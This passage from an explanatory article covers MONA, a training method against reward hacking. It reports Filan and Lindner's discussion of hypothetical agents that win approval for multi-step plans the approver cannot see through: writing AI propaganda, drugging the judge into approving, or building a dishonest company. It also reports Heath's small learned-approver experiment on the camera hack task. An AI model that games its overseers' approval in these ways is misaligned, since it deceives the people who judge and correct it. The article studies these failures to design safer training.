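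Filan put this to Lindner with Ngo's example of an agent that writes a book. The approver reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book, which is propaganda in favour of AI. If the approver would be fooled by the finished book, or thinks only about how well it will sell, they will approve the first paragraph. The agent is then rewarded for starting a long, undesirable plan, even though each score covers only one step.

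Lindner accepted that such a policy could get the best possible score under MONA, but he thought an agent would be unlikely to learn it. Training changes a model a little at a time, and the first moves towards such a plan would usually look strange, or at least a little worse than an ordinary good step. He thought Ngo's argument applied mostly to a model that was already planning to deceive its approver.

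Filan wasn't convinced and made up a case where small changes would be enough. An agent makes chemicals for a person to judge and happens to produce one that leaves the person slightly woozy and pleased. The person foresees being pleased, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. The agent then learns to make the next one a little stronger. Lindner accepted that this could happen in the story, which Filan called unrealistic, and said that the later reward was leaking into the approval.

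Filan then described more exactly when this happens. Suppose an agent sets up an unusual company structure that will make money by dishonest means.

| What the approver foresees | Score for the first step |
|---|---|
| Neither the profit nor the dishonesty | Low, because the step looks pointless |
| Both the profit and the dishonesty | Low, because the approver objects |
| The profit but not the dishonesty | High |

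Only the last approver rewards the hack. Lindner agreed, but thought a person would rarely predict a result accurately without noticing a bad way of reaching it.

It may be more common when the approver relies on other people or machines for the forecast. A prediction market gives a price without an explanation. Farquhar and colleagues note that traders in the loan task might spot that a summary will lead to high-scoring decisions based on nationality and bet accordingly, and that an approver who saw only the price would reward the summary. In Filan's example, an agent hands its task to another program or company. The approver can correctly expect the other party to do what it was told without knowing how.

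A better forecaster is therefore not always a safer approver. Someone who can barely predict an action's results gives uninformative scores but doesn't reward hacks. If their forecasts improve but their understanding of how the results come about does not, their scores can become more dangerous. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said the researchers had no general answer.

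### An approver that has to learn

In the camera experiments, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which real approvers won't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath, an independent researcher, instead tried an approver that learns from examples.

Heath's approver consisted of two simple statistical models. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to a run that ended as intended, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a run that ended in the hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

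| Training | Did the task as intended | Hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with approval from the perfect policy (original data) | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with the best learned approver (Heath's run) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from results the DeepMind researchers released. Heath checked these results but didn't reproduce them with full training runs. His check confirms what the published data contain, but it isn't an independent replication.

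In the last row, the agent didn't hack, but in about 88% of cases it didn't do the task either. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each set-up only once. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The absence of hacking is therefore almost no evidence about whether a learned approver keeps MONA safe.

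The learned approver also had two advantages that a real one might lack. It needed someone to label which runs ended in the hack, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. Because it learned from how earlier runs ended, its scores also carried information about outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues warn against deciding approval by working backwards from results, and Heath's approver comes close to doing that.

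With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task, or it might find the moves that the approver wrongly scores highly. Heath has published the code and settings, so others can try this. The original researchers may not, since one of them wrote in a comment on their blog post that the core team had moved on to other work. They had wanted to test MONA on more realistic tasks but found it too hard at the time to train language models over many steps by any method. Lindner said in the interview that such training had since become much easier.
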